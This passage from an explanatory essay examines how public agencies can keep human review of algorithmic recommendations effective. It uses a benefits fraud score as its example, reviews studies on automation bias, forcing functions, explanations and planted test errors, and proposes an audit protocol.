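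This answer depends heavily on whether the judge really adopted the reasons, and public opinion is unlikely to enforce that. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, although among Black liberals it only narrowed. It disappeared even when the human had barely looked at the recommendation.

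## Which working arrangements keep human judgement effective?

Public opinion will not push agencies to do better if people are satisfied once a human has glanced at an algorithm's recommendation. An agency that wants its officials to examine cases has to organise the work to make this possible and check that it happens. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly on online volunteers. Some popular methods have hardly any evidence to support them.

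### When a person should have the last word

Some decisions may not need a human. Liu and colleagues sort decisions by whether a human must keep control of the outcome and whether the human is likely to have information the model lacks.

| | Person and model have the same information | Person has different information |
|---|---|---|
| **Human control not required** | Automate | Divide the cases between them |
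| **Human control required** | Persuade the person to take the model's advice | Show the person how reliable each of them is likely to be |

They recommend automation in the top-left cell because studies since the 1950s have generally found that statistical models outperform people who have the same information. In the bottom-left cell, if the agency persuades its officials to accept the advice as often as possible, they keep formal authority but lose effective authority. It would be more honest for the agency to ask the legislature for permission to automate, or to give the officials something to add. An official who telephones applicants has information that the model lacks, so the agency can partly choose which column it is in.

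The hostel claim belongs in the bottom-right cell, because the official has the tenancy agreement and the law expects her to decide.

In the top-right cell, the agency sends only some cases to officials. One method, rejection learning, sends them the cases where the model is least confident. Suppose the model is correct on 90% of claims from shared addresses and 60% of claims about undeclared earnings, while officials are correct on 97% and 55%. Rejection learning would send officials the earnings claims, where they are less accurate than the model. Another method, learning to defer, also uses the officials' expected accuracy, so it would send them the shared-address claims. But it needs reliable records of how often officials are right, which many agencies lack.

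Two AI systems with similar accuracy can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. In an office with 20,000 claims a quarter, a gap of that size would mean about 1,900 extra reviews.

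### Deciding before the output appears

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept an output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants. Each participant saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

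When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion chose the ingredient it had picked 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing function. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time without a forcing function and 27% with one. Participants without any AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

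Forcing made little difference to overall accuracy, with participants finding the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered it slightly when the AI was right, by about 5 points on a rough calculation from the averages. An agency might accept that if its model makes its mistakes mainly about one group, such as hostel residents. Forcing would do more harm than good with a model that is wrong only 1% of the time. If the same effects held, officials' accuracy would rise by 19 points on one claim in a hundred and fall by 5 points on the other 99.

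The three designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment gives no reason to think that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait. However, recording officials' first answers lets the agency calculate how often they switch to right and wrong outputs.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong about the ingredient. An agency should therefore not choose a design by asking staff which one they like. The benefits may also go to the people who need them least, because *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that forcing helps people more if they enjoy effortful thinking.

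Other results are less encouraging. *Who Does What?* points to findings that forcing can even worsen automation bias, and to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

Giving people more time may not make them more independent. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which participants made an initial decision and then saw the AI's advice. They were more likely to switch to the advice when they had longer to decide. Another experiment suggested that under time pressure, showing the advice first may give a better balance of speed and accuracy. Benefits offices are usually under less time pressure than trauma teams and can take two more minutes on a claim.

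### Explanations, confidence figures and flags

Many agencies hope that officials will catch more errors if the system provides explanations for its outputs. The hotel-review experiment described earlier gave this some support, but explanations often just make people agree with the AI more. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate. For language models, *Who Does What?* cites a finding that explanations lead users to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

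An explanation is more likely to help if it gives the official something to check. For example, she can look up an address if she is told that four earlier claims gave the same one, but a chart showing that "address history" contributed 31 points to the score gives her nothing to look up.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that set out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

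Buçinca and colleagues also showed some participants a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. These participants did not do detectably better than those who saw only an explanation. A confidence figure also doesn't account for information that only the official has. For example, a model's 87% confidence may be calculated without the tenancy agreement. Liu and colleagues warn that such figures can mislead people unless designers also consider how likely the person is to be right.

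Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, a warning about the AI's bias. Forty-eight Americans without legal expertise made parole decisions on their own, with AI advice, and with both AI advice and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. The chart did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI (58.9% without the chart, 56.6% with it) or their overall accuracy, which stayed around 60%. But the average gap between a participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with AI advice alone and 14 with the chart added. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

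The unequal sample sizes may explain that result. Each participant judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with AI advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. A person who tossed a coin for every candidate would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points, almost exactly what the researchers observed. They had run a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers did not matter, but this match makes that conclusion hard to accept. Participants also rated the system with the chart as significantly harder to use.

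The wording of the output may matter more than any explanation attached to it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls about mental health crises, some involving African-American or Muslim men, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, they were supposed to call the police only if they thought the patient was likely to turn violent. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. Both groups sent the police to African-American and Muslim men more often when a biased system recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the same system only flagged a feature of the call.

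An agency could therefore show its officials a flag such as "shared address" instead of the recommendation "refuse". It is less clear from the experiment whether flags are useful, because an output that doesn't change decisions can't improve them. The people in the experiment had decided fairly without help, but if officials already distrusted hostel addresses, a flag might leave that prejudice in place.

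### Reasons, second opinions and time

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that officials document a reason for agreeing with an output as well as for rejecting it. This removes the incentive to choose whichever option takes less writing, which Polish counsellors and Home Office staff had. Nobody appears to have tested how well it works. Officials could paste in the same sentence every time, so the agency should require them to name a document in the file that supports the decision, which an auditor can then check. The agency should not accept the score as a reason.

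Whether a second reviewer improves accuracy depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Reviewer B in the earlier example catches 70 of a model's 100 wrong outputs and overrides 30 of its 900 right ones, so she gets 940 claims right. If she works with an equally good colleague who makes independent mistakes, and either of them can override the model, they catch 91 wrong outputs but also override about 59 right ones, and the total falls to 932. If a third colleague settles their disagreements instead, the total rises to about 975, which is 35 more than B gets right alone but requires 1,100 additional reviews.

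Real colleagues share training and habits, so their mistakes will overlap and the gain will be smaller. Daish and colleagues cite research in which groups reduced social bias and improved accuracy, but also evidence that cohesive groups can put agreement ahead of accuracy. The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first reviewer's decision. An agency that lacks the resources to do this for every claim could do it for a random sample of the claims where the official agreed with the model, since ordinary checks on overrides miss these.

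Lower caseloads would give officials time to disagree. The evidence on workload is mixed, according to Liu and colleagues. In some studies, overloaded people relied more on algorithms, while in others they stopped responding to them. Too little time can make a review pointless. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave twelve experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role and contact with other reviewers.

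Staff who override also need protection from blame. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that leaders who adopt a flawed system without evidence that anyone can oversee it should not be able to shift the blame onto staff, though he thinks staff still bear some responsibility. An agency could start by leaving override counts out of performance reviews.

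### Planting known errors

An agency cannot tell from any of these arrangements whether its officials notice wrong outputs, and the officials may not know either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. They were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed those defects.

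An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by putting files with known errors among the real ones. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for scientific work that would transfer well to a benefits office. Somebody first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy. They then introduce a single error and record whether the reviewer finds it, how long it takes and what material the reviewer had. Because they changed only one thing, they can tell exactly what the reviewer missed.

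For the hostel claim, the agency would take a closed file from an honest applicant, change the names and attach a score of 87. It could also estimate the score's influence by giving other officials the same file with a score of 12.

The method covers only errors that an official could detect from the file. It also overstates how well officials catch errors if the planted ones are easier to spot than the model's real ones. The agency should therefore base its planted errors on mistakes that were discovered on appeal.

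### Making the institution prove its case

Green would put most of the burden on the agency instead of the reviewer. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in a written report why the decision is suitable for one. Some uses, such as predictive policing, would be off limits however accurate the system was. For other uses, Green considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

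One proposal is to let the algorithm decide most or all cases when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, because too much human involvement could make decisions worse. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy. They would also decide alone in the remaining situations, unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

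Green wants those tests done before an agency uses the system. Researchers would study lay people first, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then professionals. The agency could adopt the system only if it seemed likely to improve decisions and if people could do the oversight expected of them. The agency would then monitor overrides for problems such as racial disparities. An elected body or the public would have to approve the report. A 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

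This is a better approach than assuming that oversight works, but it has two weaknesses. A laboratory test cannot easily reproduce a supervisor who resents overrides or a queue of thirty files, which were the main problems in Poland, so the agency needs to keep testing in daily work after launch. Green's proposal also treats human decisions as the safe default, but the bail judges who mostly chose worse than the algorithm suggest that this is sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing an algorithm with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", what the organisation would do without it, and an agency's report should include evidence on how well that alternative works.

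### A protocol for the fraud score

Suppose ten officials decide 20,000 benefit claims a quarter, or about 31 per official per working day, and spend ten minutes on each claim. They need to be able to disagree with the model, because they have evidence it doesn't have and the law requires them to decide. Their agency could adopt the following protocol.

1. **Test before launch.** The officials review closed files at their normal pace, 100 of them with wrong scores and 400 with right ones. The agency introduces the score only if they pass the test described below.
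2. **First finding.** An official opens a claim and sees any factual flag, such as "shared address", but no score. She records what she would decide and names the document that supports it.
3. **Final decision.** The score appears. She confirms or changes her decision and gives a reason in either case.
4. **Log.** The system records both decisions, the reasons, the score, the version of the model, the documents she opened and the time she spent.
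5. **Planted files.** Each quarter the officials receive 100 files with wrong scores and 100 with right scores, 20 files per official.
6. **Second opinion.** A colleague independently decides 1,000 of the claims on which the official and the model agreed.
7. **Suspension.** If officials catch fewer than 60 of the 100 wrong scores, the agency stops showing them the score until it has found out why.

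The figure of 60 depends on what the agency will tolerate, which in this example is a detection rate of 70% but not 50%. Chance will sometimes make a good office look bad or a bad one look good. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in repeated independent trials, gives the probability of each mistake.

| Wrong scores planted | Suspend if officials catch fewer than | Chance of suspending an office that catches 70% | Chance of passing an office that catches 50% |
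|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 11% | 25% |
| 50 | 30 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 60 | 1% | 3% |

With only 20 planted errors, an office that misses half of them would pass a quarter of the time. A hundred planted errors are enough to judge an office of ten officials, but each official then sees only ten, which is far too few to judge individuals. If nine officials catch 75% and one catches 25%, the office as a whole catches 70% and the weak official goes unnoticed. Even after a year, when each official has seen 40 planted errors, the margin of error for one who catches 70% is about 14 percentage points.

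Someone must also act on the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from recruitment in which reviewers of individual applicants report problems to colleagues who track differences between groups, and both report to compliance staff. In the benefits office, compliance staff should run the planted files and have the power to suspend the score, because a manager with a queue to clear has a reason to put it off.

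Delay is a serious objection. If the first finding and the written reasons add two minutes to each claim, they take 667 hours a quarter. The planted files take about 40 hours and the second opinions 167. Together they add about 25% to the workload, which is nearly two full-time officials' work. Without extra staff, applicants would probably wait longer. The agency could save most of this time by asking for a first finding only on claims with high scores. It would also have to include some randomly chosen claims with low scores, because otherwise officials would know from the request that the score was high.

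Staff may also game the test. Liu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and describe child-welfare caseworkers who manipulated an algorithm's inputs to get the result they wanted. Officials could catch all 100 planted errors by overriding every score, but they would then also override the 100 correct scores, so the agency should set a limit on wrong overrides as well. Managers could cheat by planting obvious errors, which is another reason to have someone outside the office plant them.

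Others may object that planting files deceives staff. The agency can tell officials in advance that it plants files, how many there are and what it does with the results, and keep secret only which files they are. It should use individual officials' results for training and not for discipline, since they are too imprecise to justify punishment. The system must also stop planted files before they trigger a payment or a letter.

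Suspending the score may lead to more wrong decisions if the model is more accurate than officials working alone, even though the officials were poor at overseeing it. An agency in that position could ask for legal authority to automate the decisions openly, with notice to applicants and a right to human review. If it keeps the score and the reviewers as they are, it should stop telling applicants that an official made the decision.
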